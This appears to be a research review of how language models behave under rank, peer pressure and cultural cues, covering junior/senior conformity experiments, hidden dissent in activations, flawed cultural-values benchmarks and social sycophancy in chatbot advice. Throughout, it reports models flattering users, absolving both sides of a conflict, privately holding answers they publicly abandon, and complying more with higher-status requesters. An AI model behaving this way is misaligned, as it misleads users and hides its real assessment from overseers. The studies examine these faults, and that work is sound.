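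Divergence stayed close to zero in two of the versions meant to strengthen the junior's own view, even though they warn that opposing the senior could do damage. They also warn that supporting a bad candidate or a weak bill could bring criticism later. With a risk on each side, the models kept to the view that went with their role.

As Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues stress, no prompt told the junior to agree or to please anyone, but some come close. In the climate dispute, the models read that members who neglect the coalition's unity "will likely not get funding", which makes it fairly clear which answer is rewarded. The models inferred how to act from a stated consequence, which takes more than following an instruction to "preserve harmony" but less than recognising unprompted that they should be careful with a senior colleague.

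### What an off-the-record reply can show

An off-the-record reply is a second piece of text, written for a different audience. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues warn that it does not reveal what a model believes any more directly than a public reply does.

One reason to treat the confidential statement with caution is that the model can read its earlier public statements when it writes it. If the transcript shows the model opposing a promotion and then supporting it, the model has to explain the switch in its confidential reply, and loyalty to a sponsor is the obvious explanation. That explanation may be correct, or it may be a plausible story that the model composed afterwards, as a person might.

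The phrase "off the record" could also prompt models to express disagreement, because people who speak off the record in news reports and fiction usually reveal that they disagree with the official line. If this were the whole explanation, the senior should have diverged too, since it had the same invitation and was defending a position with known weaknesses. The senior's label hardly ever changed, but its private text sometimes contained doubts. Claude, as the coalition chair, conceded off the record that its own proposal was "weaker than I've made it sound publicly". The chair had no superior in the conversation, so a private doubt behind a confident public statement is not always a sign of deference.

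The split extended beyond the labels. The researchers removed them and used a classifier to judge whether the rest of the two statements contradicted each other. It found contradictions in 2.1% of the junior's turns in the baseline and 19.4% under pressure. The questionnaire answers differed less. Under pressure, the junior admitted to more professional and relational risk in private than in public, but the difference averaged only 3% of the scale. Much of that came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers shifted by 16%.

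### Roles with no favours or threats

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested the effect of rank when the prompt mentions no favour or threat. They gave six models 14 pairs of jobs, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, with short descriptions of imaginary people in each job. Human annotators judged that 96.5% of the pairs differed in status. The researchers then looked for four patterns known from conversations between people.

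Leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than the people they lead. GPT-4.1 reproduced this pattern clearly. Words such as "we" and "our" made up 3.66% of what its high-status speakers said and 2.94% of what its low-status speakers said, while words such as "I" and "my" made up 1.66% and 2.32% respectively. GPT-5 behaved similarly. The pattern was weaker in two Llama models and absent in Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3-Med.

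People of lower status also tend to adapt their style to the other person's, which linguists call language coordination. To measure it, the researchers first had principals talk to principals and teachers to teachers to find each job's usual rate of articles, prepositions and six other kinds of common word. In mixed conversations, they then counted for how many of the eight kinds a speaker's rate was closer to the usual rate for the partner's job than to that for the speaker's own. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 7.1 in low-status roles and 6.4 in high-status ones. The two GPT models scored about 4 in either role, roughly what chance would give. No model's difference between roles was statistically significant. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reports that lower-status agents were more likely to coordinate, which is a stronger claim than the result supports.

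The other two patterns concern giving way. In one test, an agent tried to persuade another, starting with arguments from existing persuasion dialogues. In the other, an agent made a request that models should refuse. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the second agent had been persuaded or had complied.

| Model | Persuaded by lower-status speaker | Persuaded by higher-status speaker | Complied with lower-status requester | Complied with higher-status requester |
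|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 26.6 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.9 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3 | 24.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9 | 18.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

The higher-status speaker did better in every comparison, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points for persuasion and 2.0 to 3.7 for compliance. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's verdicts in about 80% of the conversations they checked. If GPT-5's errors were equally common in both conditions, they would tend to shrink a gap rather than create one. But if job titles affected its verdicts, even a slight bias could produce gaps this small.

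A more serious problem is that reversing the ranks also changes who has to be persuaded, from the teacher to the principal. If models write teachers as more obliging than principals, teachers will give way more often whatever the other speaker's rank. Keeping the teacher and varying only the other speaker, from principal to fellow teacher to trainee, would remove this problem.

Vijjini and colleagues also tried to remove these effects by instructing the models to show no authority bias. Low-status speakers then persuaded GPT-5 in 1.6% of conversations and high-status speakers in 1.8%. The gap shrank to almost nothing, but mainly because hardly anyone could persuade the model any more, which is different from judging an argument without regard to who makes it. The open models changed much less.

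Vijjini told Science News that models are "simply copying" what happens in real conversations. The study offers some indirect support for this. In two families of models, versions trained on people's preferences between answers had about the same persuasion gap as versions trained only on example answers, so preference training probably did not create the gap. But the example answers also showed the models how an assistant should behave. Testing where the gap came from would require a model trained only on general text, without such examples.

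### When the prompt says whose judgement counts

In Barkett's pilot, where the prompt did not state whose judgement took precedence, the gap between junior and senior copies was about the same as the largest gaps that Vijjini and colleagues found with job roles. The 35-point gap in his experiment with film ratings may therefore not reflect a much stronger effect.

The two studies also set different standards for giving way. Barkett counted any movement of more than 0.01 towards the partner's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, so a copy that went from 0.70 to 0.72 had given way. Vijjini and colleagues counted an agent as giving way only if their judge concluded that it had been persuaded. Like the original experiment with people, Barkett's prompts also presented taking a partner's advice as legitimate, which makes a small concession easy.

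When both copies had the same status, they gave way in 42.5% and 44.1% of trials. The junior label raised this to 59.2%, and the senior label lowered it to 24.1%. The senior label's effect also matters at work, since a boss who stops listening can miss a good objection even if the employee states it plainly.

A model that gives way to a "senior expert" may be responding to expertise rather than rank. A trainee who disagrees with an expert about a film review has some reason to think he misread it, and it would be sensible to adjust his rating even if the expert had no authority over him. The copies saw only each other's ratings, without any arguments, so the label was the main clue to whose rating was better. To separate rank from expertise, the boss in the survey case could be a lawyer and the trainee a statistician. A model that moved towards the boss on a question of statistics would then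 be responding to rank. Barkett also collected only one revised rating from each copy and no confidential one, so his results can't show whether the junior changed its mind or just went along.

Together, these experiments suggest that a job title alone shifts models' behaviour by a few percentage points, and that the large shifts come when the prompt adds something to the title, such as a rule of precedence, a debt or a threat to someone's career. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but a test that describes a boss who controls the employee's promotion measures something different from one that only uses the word "boss".

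### Private agreement behind a public hedge

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found that in groups of equals, the gap between public and private answers hid agreement rather than dissent. Ten copies of a model discussed a factual question, such as where a Dutch painter was born, for 16 rounds. Either one or three of them kept asserting the same false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each ordinary agent for its answer in a separate call that the others could not see.

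When no agent pushed the false answer, 0.6% of ordinary agents ended up with it. One persistent agent raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. In groups with three persistent agents, ordinary agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of the turns in which they had heard it, but endorsed it publicly in 19.7%. Most of those who had privately adopted it hedged, changed the subject or said nothing about it.

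In private, each agent was asked to answer based on its knowledge and the discussion, so it might just have been summarising what others had said. To check this, Huang and colleagues asked the same agents for their own view. The share giving the false answer at the end fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. When the agents were asked what the group had concluded, the share rose to 61.5%. The agents could therefore tell the two questions apart to some extent, but just over half still gave the false answer as their own view.

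The results probably differ from those in the workplace disputes because the questions and the pressure were different. A model may be unsure where an obscure painter was born, so confident repetition can work as evidence. No agent in the group outranked another, and there were no consequences for agreeing or disagreeing, so an agent had no reason to fake either. In the workplace disputes, the role supplied an opinion in two cases out of three, and the senior could penalise the agent for expressing it. Social psychologists similarly distinguish people who agree in public without being convinced from people who are convinced but don't show it.

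This makes a hedge hard to interpret. If the employee asks the boss "how would the two halves fit together?", he may be hinting at an objection, or he may already have accepted the form and be asking about a detail. His politeness score would be the same either way. Only his private answer, or what he does when the form is about to go out, would show whether he objects.

Public agreement may also lead to private agreement. When agents that still gave the true answer privately endorsed the false one in public, they held the false answer privately after 39.7% of those turns, compared with 2.3% when they corrected it. To rule out the possibility that agents had changed their minds before endorsing the claim, Huang and colleagues looked at those that spoke first in a round, before others could sway them, and found a similar gap (27.8% against 1.8%). Agents that endorsed the claim may already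 have been less sure, so this doesn't prove that endorsing a claim changes a model's mind. It does suggest that a single private reply, collected at the start of a conversation, could miss a later change.

Both studies tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and its results show why divergence is a poor measure of independence. It was one of the steadiest models in the workplace disputes, with divergence of 12% to 13% under pressure, but in the factual discussions it ended up with the false answer more often than any other model.

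### Premises that outlast the answer

A model still writes its private replies for a reader. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tried to avoid this problem by examining the activations of four open models at the moment they gave in to their peers.

Ni and Zou's questions have two steps. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. They call the unstated middle step, Spain, the bridge. The model first answers alone. Then three scripted peers give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and a moderator asks the model to complete the sentence again. If it now answers "Rome", the researchers check whether its activations still point to Spain.

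They read the activations with the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a pattern in the middle of the network is preparing the model to say. For each answer, they calculated the share of preselected layers in which the bridge was among the top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of 128,000 to 262,000. They then subtracted the same figure for an unrelated country or city. A score of 0 means that the two words reach the top 100 in equally many layers, and 1 would mean that the bridge does so in every layer and the unrelated word in none.

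In the main test, the model could see its first answer in the conversation. In a second test, Ni and Zou replaced that answer with "answer submitted". The scores are for agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Bridge score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
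| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Three of the four models still clearly represented the original bridge while stating the peers' answer when their first answer was visible, and all four did when it was hidden. The result with the answer hidden rules out the possibility that they were only reading "Spain" back from their earlier "Madrid". Hiding the first answer also changed how often Qwen3.5-4B gave in, from almost never to nearly always. Whether a prompt shows the employee's earlier objection to the boss could therefore matter as much as how it describes the boss.

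Ni and Zou describe the bridge as a premise rather than a belief. A model that reads a question about the Sagrada Familia may represent Spain internally whatever it answers, just as a person persuaded that the capital is Rome would presumably still think of Spain. The case for dissent is stronger if the premise can still lead back to the original answer. To test this, Ni and Zou added the pattern for the original bridge to the activations of agents that had given in. This restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated bridge. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, with overlapping margins of error, and in the other two models adding the pattern had no effect. These percentages are for the intervention strength that worked best, which Ni and Zou chose after seeing the results.

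In the control test that comes closest to having a boss, a coordinator ordered every agent to give the wrong answer regardless of what it believed, and nearly all obeyed. The bridge score fell from 0.48 to 0.79 when the models answered alone to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and between 0.00 and 0.04 in the others. An agent that has been told what to say doesn't need to work out its own answer, so there may be no premise to find. A high score is therefore informative, but a score near zero does not show that the agent was convinced. Similarly, a model that reads a harmony instruction as an order to agree might never work out what is wrong with the boss's plan, and would then have no private objection.

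### Looking for rank itself

The peers in both experiments are equals, so a surviving premise is not evidence about hierarchy. Ni and Zou cite related work on authority figures, including *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which they summarise as finding that the correct answer is overridden or erased in the later layers of the network. Studies of this kind track what happens to the answer, but a model could lose its answer under pressure from a professor because it represents the professor as a superior, as an expert, or as someone who sounds certain.

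Evidence that a model represents rank would have to come from an internal signal for rank. The technique of reading an unstated premise from the activations could help. A prompt might say that Anna approves Ben's holidays and that Ben approves the employee's, without giving anyone a title. The employee then disagrees with Anna about the online form. Suppose a researcher used a lens or a probe and found "superior" in the activations as the employee began to reply, then "subordinate" after reversing the chain of approvals. The model would have inferred the ranks from the approvals. As with any probe, the researcher would then have to swap the two patterns and check whether the employee objected to Anna more plainly.

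## What models advise an employee who disagrees with a manager

An employee can also ask a chatbot whether to object at all. Here the model recommends what someone else should do, rather than drafting the email or playing the employee. Its advice is therefore better evidence of the norm it applies to other people, which matters for the strongest sense of "internalise". But the advice may reflect more than rank, since a model that judges the boss to be wrong may still tell the user to stay quiet because he could lose his job.

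### The same manager in ten countries

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, each ending "What should I do?" Most concern family, marriage or religion, but one is close to the survey case. In it, the user is certain that a manager's decision is wrong and knows a better approach, but people in this workplace consider it disrespectful to object openly to a senior, and doing so can damage a career. The user's colleagues recommend keeping quiet.

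The dilemmas came in four versions:

- in English, with no country mentioned
- in the local language, with no country mentioned
- in the local language, with a sentence such as "I am from India"
- in English, with the same sentence

The models answered the plain English version once, for the United States, and the other three versions for each of nine more countries. That makes 28 versions of each dilemma and 840 answers in all.

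Two other language models rated every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their ratings. The study then compared this score with a benchmark from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs:

gap = score of the advice − benchmark for that country

A positive gap is supposed to mean that the advice was more individualist than local people are. The average gap was +0.76, and the largest was Nigeria's, at +1.85.

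The dilemma about the manager had a gap of −0.26, the only clearly negative gap among the ten dilemmas. Jeripity Venkata concludes that models are individualist about private life but deferential at work, perhaps because they learned from human resources guides and management forums. Japan had a gap of −0.43 and was the only country with a negative average, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of a hierarchical, group-minded society. Both conclusions depend on the benchmark, which is wrong.

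### What the survey questions ask

The study identifies its survey questions by their codes. In the master questionnaire for the same wave of the World Values Survey, which began in 2017, four of the five codes belong to different questions from the ones the study describes.

| Code | Described in the study as | Actual question |
|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Deference to authority | Confidence in the government |
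| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Q45 | Attitudes to divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion in one's life |

The study's benchmark for challenging a manager was how much people trust their government, but someone can distrust the government and still never contradict a boss. The study did not use answers to the survey's questions about divorce (Q185) and obedience in children (Q17).

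Jeripity Venkata checked the benchmark by having GPT-4o independently match the dilemmas to the five topics. GPT-4o mostly agreed with the study's choices, but this check could only show that "authority" was a sensible topic for the manager dilemma and could not reveal that Q71 was about something else.

The scaling is wrong too. To put each national average x on a scale from 1 to 5, the study gives this formula:

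benchmark = 1 + 4 × (x − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

The study describes the minimum and maximum as the ends of the answer scale. A benchmark of exactly 5.00 would then require every respondent in a country to have given the same extreme answer. Japan has a 5.00 on Q45, which asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing (1), something respondents don't mind (2) or a bad thing (3). But in the Japanese data from the World Values Survey (2023), 80.6% of respondents said it would be a bad thing, 16.7% didn't mind and 1.8% said it would be a good thing. The average is 2.794, which should give a benchmark of 4.59. In Nigeria, 90.6% called it a good thing, according to the World Values Survey (2024). The Nigerian average of 1.100 should give a benchmark of 1.20, but the study has 1.00.

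The American figure shows what happened. The average in the World Values Survey data for the United States is 1.564. With Nigeria's average as the minimum and Japan's as the maximum, the formula gives

1 + 4 × (1.564 − 1.100) ÷ (2.794 − 1.100) = 2.10

which is exactly the study's benchmark for the United States. So the scale for Q45 runs from the most authority-minded country to the least, instead of from one end of the answers to the other. The match also confirms that the study really used the answers about respect for authority for its "divorce" benchmark and did not just misprint a code.

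Even with the right questions, the gap between the judges' score and the benchmark score would not measure how far advice departs from local values, because the two scales measure different things. A 3 from the judges means balanced advice, while a 3 on this benchmark means halfway between Nigeria and Japan.

### Which findings survive

The comparisons with local values are no longer supported. These include the average gap of +0.76, the especially large gap for Nigeria, the deferential advice about managers and the reversal for Japan. Results that compare one set of answers with another can still hold, because the judges' scores do not depend on the benchmark.

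The study reports gaps for individual dilemmas rather than scores, but adding the average benchmark back recovers the scores.

| Dilemma | Reported gap | Average benchmark | Score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a career after marriage (women) | +1.85 | 2.41 | 4.3 |
| Arranged marriage | +1.78 | 2.43 | 4.2 |
| Unhappy marriage | +1.44 | 2.43 | 3.9 |
| Religious event or career | −0.04 | 3.27 | 3.2 |
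| Challenging a manager | −0.26 | 3.37 | 3.1 |

The advice about the manager scored 3.1, almost exactly in the middle of the scale, and looked deferential only because the benchmark was a little higher. If the study had used Q45, which at least mentions authority, the gap would have been about +0.7, and the same answers would have looked too individualist. Hofstede's question about how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers would be a better benchmark than either.

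The models' advice about the manager was less individualist than their advice about marriage, and less individualist than their average of 3.8 across all ten dilemmas. The prompt's warning that an open objection could harm the user's career may explain this, since even an adviser who ignored rank would recommend caution after reading it. The dilemma has no matching version in which a trainee made the bad decision, so the results don't show whether the models were responding to the manager's rank or to the career risk.

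A score near 3 could also come from very different advice. The models might have told half of the users to speak up and half to keep quiet, or told everyone to raise the problem with the manager in private, which would respect the prompt's norm against objecting *openly*. Jeripity Venkata writes that the models tended to recommend caution and deference over speaking up, but a rating for individualism doesn't show how many of them recommended telling the manager.

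Another problem with the result for Japan is that its benchmark is 5.00 in four of the ten dilemmas, so the gap in those four could never be positive. When the study left out the three dilemmas about marriage and gender, Japan's gap grew to −0.48, but two of the remaining seven still had a benchmark of 5.00 and three used confidence in the government. Advice to Japanese users scored 3.7 on average, about the same as advice to Mexican and Chinese users, while advice to Indian users scored 3.0. So the models did not single out Japan as especially group-minded. Most Japanese respondents rejected greater respect for authority, which is a good reason to distrust the image of a deferential Japan but does not show that these models relied on that image.

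The effect of naming a country can be measured without a benchmark. In English, answers scored 4.23 when no country was mentioned and 3.71 on average when the user named one of the nine countries. The judges knew each user's supposed country, which could have influenced their ratings. Nigeria allows a rough check because its "local language" is English, so its prompt without a country was identical to the one for the United States. The two sets of answers scored 4.17 and 4.23, so the judges' knowledge seems to have made little difference there.

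In the local languages, the effect varied a great deal:

| Country | No country named | Country named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | −0.53 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | −0.45 |
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.77 | −0.40 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | −0.27 |
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | −0.22 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | −0.11 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | −0.02 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | +0.05 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | +0.17 |

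Part of the reason may be how much information the label adds. A message in Spanish could come from any of about twenty countries, so "I am from Mexico" is new information. A message in Japanese almost certainly comes from someone Japanese, yet stating the nationality still changed the advice. Each score averages only 30 answers, so changes of about 0.1 could be chance.

These figures combine all ten dilemmas, so they don't show whether the label made the models more careful about managers or changed only their advice about marriage.

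The evidence that language affects the advice is weaker. When both versions named the country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English (p = 0.017), while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist (p = 0.034). GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. Neither Claude's nor Gemini's difference would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons across three models, though Claude's only just misses the threshold.

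### An honest user and an indirect custom

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) made models choose between a local custom and a personal preference, rather than asking how individualist an answer sounds. They introduce their test, PACT, with the example of a user who values honesty and wonders whether to correct a coworker publicly in a place where people expect indirect feedback.

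Each scene has an "actor", who has to do something, and a "receiver", in whose country it happens. The researchers took the customs from two existing collections, the larger of which covers 149 countries. GPT-4o wrote a plausible preference that conflicts with each custom, and human annotators checked a sample. The researchers then varied who held the preference (the actor, the receiver or both) and each person's country, age and gender.

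The six models in the main test, most of them small, differed widely. Mistral-7B almost always followed the custom, even when both people would have preferred to ignore it. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini let personal preferences override it most often. The models were more willing to allow a preference for directness than one based on convenience or habit, so they might accept an employee's open disagreement more readily when the reason is "I believe in being honest" than when it is "it's quicker to say it now".

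The country context shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models enforced customs more in scenes set in East, Southeast and South Asia and the Middle East, and less in Western and Latin American ones. This partly matches Jeripity Venkata's study, where naming China or India made advice more collectivist and naming Germany did not. The results differ for Mexico, which had the largest label effect in that study.

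Models also applied customs most strictly when both people came from the same country, and gave foreigners more freedom. A model might therefore advise an American employee in Osaka that it is fine to be blunt, but advise a Japanese colleague with the same objection against it. People often make the same allowance for outsiders. But the Japanese colleague may dislike the custom just as much, and would get less help departing from it.

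Borah and colleagues then asked 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in 63 scenes and what would be socially appropriate. Brazilians and Indians chose personal preference over custom more often than they thought appropriate, while South Africans and Americans followed custom more often than they thought propriety required. A model that predicts behaviour only from what a country considers proper would therefore be wrong about what some of its people would do.

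The country where the scene took place best predicted people's answers, as it did the models', while age and gender had no significant effect. The researchers measured agreement as the share of participants who chose the more popular option, so a 70–30 split counts as 0.70. People agreed least about scenes set in their own country, perhaps because they know how often their compatriots break a custom and when nobody minds, whereas they may know little more about a foreign country than the custom itself.

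A single "correct" answer for a country is doubtful when its people disagree, and a model can match the majority answer without reflecting that disagreement. Of the models Borah and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-mini matched the majority choice best. They also varied the persona each model was told to adopt and compared how much its answers varied with how much people disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest correlation, but it was only 0.24. A model with this weakness could tell an Indian employee that "in India, people don't contradict a manager" even if Indians are split on what to do in that employee's situation.

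Telling the models to answer as a person of a given country, age and gender did not reliably reduce the average error in how often they allowed a preference. The error fell from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen-3-4B but rose from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek-7B-Chat.

PACT provides less evidence about hierarchy than its opening example suggests. It varies age and gender but not rank, and correcting a coworker is different from correcting a boss. None of the five countries in the human study is in East Asia, the region researchers most often associate with a norm of indirect correction. The two options also leave out a solution that many experienced employees would prefer, in which the honest user could correct the coworker plainly but in private, like the public-face reply in the survey case.

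### Protecting the face of the person who asks

An employee who asks a chatbot for advice also has face to protect. He may want to hear that he is right about the survey and brave to consider speaking up. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face. Earlier tests of sycophancy checked whether models agreed with false statements, such as a wrong answer to a sum. Questions about how to treat other people rarely have a correct answer to check against, so Cheng and colleagues compared models' responses with people's.

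They tested 11 models on general requests for advice and on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models preserved the user's face 45 percentage points more often than people did, even in posts where the user had clearly misbehaved. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes a user who found no bins in a park and left his rubbish on a tree branch. People told him he should have taken it home, while GPT-4o called his intention to clean up "commendable".

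The earlier version, with eight older models, shows how they did it on open-ended questions:

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| Indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 90% | 60% |
| Suggesting only coping or reflection | 53% | 17% |

In Brown and Levinson's terms, validation protects the user's positive face, and the other three protect his negative face by not imposing on him. Accepting the user's framing matters especially at work. If someone asks how to approach a "difficult coworker", a model that responds only with tips has accepted that the coworker is difficult. Similarly, an employee who asks how to handle a boss "who ignores the evidence" may get advice based on his own account of the boss. But the boss might have chosen the online form because the money for telephone interviews had run out.

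Cheng and colleagues also gave models both sides of the same moral conflict, told once by the person in the wrong and once by the person wronged. In 48% of cases, the models told both that they had done nothing wrong. The two verdicts are hard to reconcile, so this is stronger evidence than a warm tone, which can be appropriate. But some of it could be leniency, since a model that hardly ever blames anyone would absolve both sides regardless of who was asking.

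Newer models still do this, and how often depends on how people reach them. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the Reddit tests with ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used both the consumer apps and the programming interface (API), through which developers and most researchers send prompts. Combining all the measures, they found sycophancy in these shares of cases:

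| Model | Through the API | In the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

All four softened their criticism more in the app. DeepSeek's overall score was lower in the app because it absolved both sides of a conflict in 43.0% of cases, compared with 82.3% through the API. Companies add their own instructions to the apps, which may explain the differences, but the study could not test this. Jeripity Venkata sent all the dilemmas through APIs with no added instructions, so an employee who types the question about the manager into an app may get different advice.

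Klem and Peters point out that softened criticism can be ordinary politeness, and that the forum's verdicts reflect one online community. Those verdicts may be a poor guide to how people in a Seoul office would judge someone who contradicted his manager.

### The user's face against the boss's

Protecting the user's face can conflict with protecting the boss's. Suppose the employee writes: "My boss is switching our survey to an online form halfway through, which is a stupid idea. Should I tell him so in tomorrow's meeting?" A chatbot could give any of these invented replies:

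- "You clearly know your field, and you deserve to be heard. Speak up tomorrow."
- "He may feel embarrassed in front of the team. It's probably best to let this one go."
- "Ask him today, in private, why he wants the form, and warn him that the two halves won't compare. He may have a reason you haven't heard."

Advice to speak up tomorrow flatters the user but makes the boss lose face, while advice to let the matter go protects the boss but lets the survey fail. Advice to see the boss in private avoids both problems, though it makes the user lose a little face by suggesting that they may not know the whole story. It would probably score near the middle of the individualism scale, as the models' advice about the manager did.

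However, advice to stay silent can protect the employee as well as the boss. "Let this one go" spares them both an awkward conversation. Cheng and colleagues count advice that only helps someone cope as protecting the user's negative face, because it doesn't require the user to do anything difficult. A model trained to please its users could therefore recommend silence to a nervous employee and confrontation to an angry one, regardless of the boss's rank.

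Telling the model about a conflict from both sides could help separate these explanations. For example, an employee objects in a meeting, his boss overrules him, and each then asks the model whether he was in the wrong.

| What drives the verdict | When the employee asks | When the boss asks |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the user | "You were right to object" | "You were right to overrule him" |
| Deference to rank | "You should have kept quiet" | "You were right to overrule him" |
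| The quality of the survey | "You were right to object" | "You should have listened" |

Neither person's question is enough alone, because two of the explanations would lead to the same verdict on it. A third version, in which the employee contradicts a trainee instead of the manager, would show whether the verdict "you should have kept quiet" depends on rank or applies to any argument in a meeting.

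One pair of posts that Klem and Peters print involves people of unequal standing. A 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry with a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other version the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. The model told both they were not wrong, siding with whoever was asking, parent or child. Klem and Peters chose the pair to illustrate sycophancy, so it does not show how often models ignore rank in this way.

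## Telling a stereotype from a grasp of the situation

When a chatbot advises an employee in Osaka to object in private, it may be using what he has told it about his boss, or only the fact that he works in Japan. Both can lead to the same good advice, so the difference shows only when details about the boss or the office change and the country stays the same.

### True generalisations and stereotypes

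The generalisation "Japanese employees soften their objections more than Americans do" is accurate as a statement about averages, at least for the emails that Sakai and colleagues collected. An accurate generalisation gets a group's average right, and ideally also how much its members differ.

A stereotype is a generalisation about a group that someone applies to a case without regard to evidence about that case. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) use the word in nearly the same sense in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, following the psychologists Susan Fiske and Steven Neuberg, and add that it does not imply intentional bias. On this definition, even a true generalisation can serve as a stereotype. The sentence about Japanese employees may be true, but a model is stereotyping if it still applies that sentence to an employee after reading that this employee is different.

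Understanding a case means drawing conclusions from what is known about the people in it, and using generalisations to fill the gaps. Three invented workplaces show how this can go wrong:

- A junior analyst in Osaka has always said exactly what she thinks in meetings. A model that fills her email with apologies ignores what it knows about her. But her bluntness is evidence about her, and says little about how her boss takes it.
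- At a family-owned shipping firm in Rotterdam, staff address the director by his surname and nobody contradicts him in front of others. The Dutch have a reputation for plain speaking, so a model that follows the country label would recommend an open objection, which could be a serious mistake here.
- A start-up in Seoul has dropped job titles, and everyone uses first names. A model might conclude that rank no longer matters, but the founder still sets the salaries. That model would have exchanged a stereotype about Korean firms for one about start-ups. How the founder reacted the last time somebody disagreed would be much better evidence.

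A reasonable criterion is that a model understands the situation if it lets evidence about this boss and this office outweigh the country label. The label doesn't have to lose all its influence. Suppose that 30% of bosses in country A and 60% in country B welcome open objections. The employee mentions that his boss recently thanked someone for contradicting her in a meeting, and bosses who welcome objections are six times as likely to do this as bosses who don't. By Bayes' rule,

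odds after the evidence = odds before × 6

In country A, the odds rise from 30:70 to 180:70, a probability of 72%. A second, independent incident multiplies the odds by six again.

| What the model knows | Country A | Country B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| The country and one incident | 72% | 90% | 18 points |
| The country and two incidents | 94% | 98% | 4 points |

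A model that stereotypes would stay close to the first row, and so would an adviser who had perfectly accurate national statistics but never listened to the employee.

### When a generalisation is the best guess

People use generalisations too, and often they should. An engineer in Chicago writing to a manager in Osaka for the first time knows nothing about her. Advice to be a little more formal than usual is better than no advice, and if it is wrong, the engineer can be more relaxed in the second email.

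Norms are also partly shared expectations. If everyone in an office expects juniors to object in private, a junior who objects openly will surprise people, even if most of them would prefer more openness. The blunt analyst in Osaka may know herself well and still need to know what her colleagues expect. A model can tell her the local norm without stereotyping, as long as it doesn't assume that she or her boss must follow it.

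So a model isn't at fault merely for treating Japan and the Netherlands differently when it knows nothing else. But its default can be wrong about the group, for example by exaggerating how much two countries differ, or the model can keep using the default despite evidence that should have changed it. The second fault defines stereotyping, but most experiments on models and culture test for the first.

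### How profiles pull people towards their group

Zhong and colleagues tried to measure how much individual difference a model erases when it adapts to a user's background. They took 1,000 anonymous people from the World Values Survey and asked seven models to answer 55 of the survey's questions for each of them. The models answered under three conditions:

- with no information about the person
- with a profile giving age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status
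- with a conversation about careers or investments in place of the profile

The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between a model's answers and the person's real ones. Their measure of lost individuality, the homogenisation rate, starts from the centre of a demographic group, meaning its median answer to each question. The rate is the share of people for whom

distance(model's answers, group centre) < distance(person's own answers, group centre)

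The rate was about 50% when the researchers replaced the model's answers with those of a random member of the same group. The conversation columns below show averages over the two topics.

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, conversation | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
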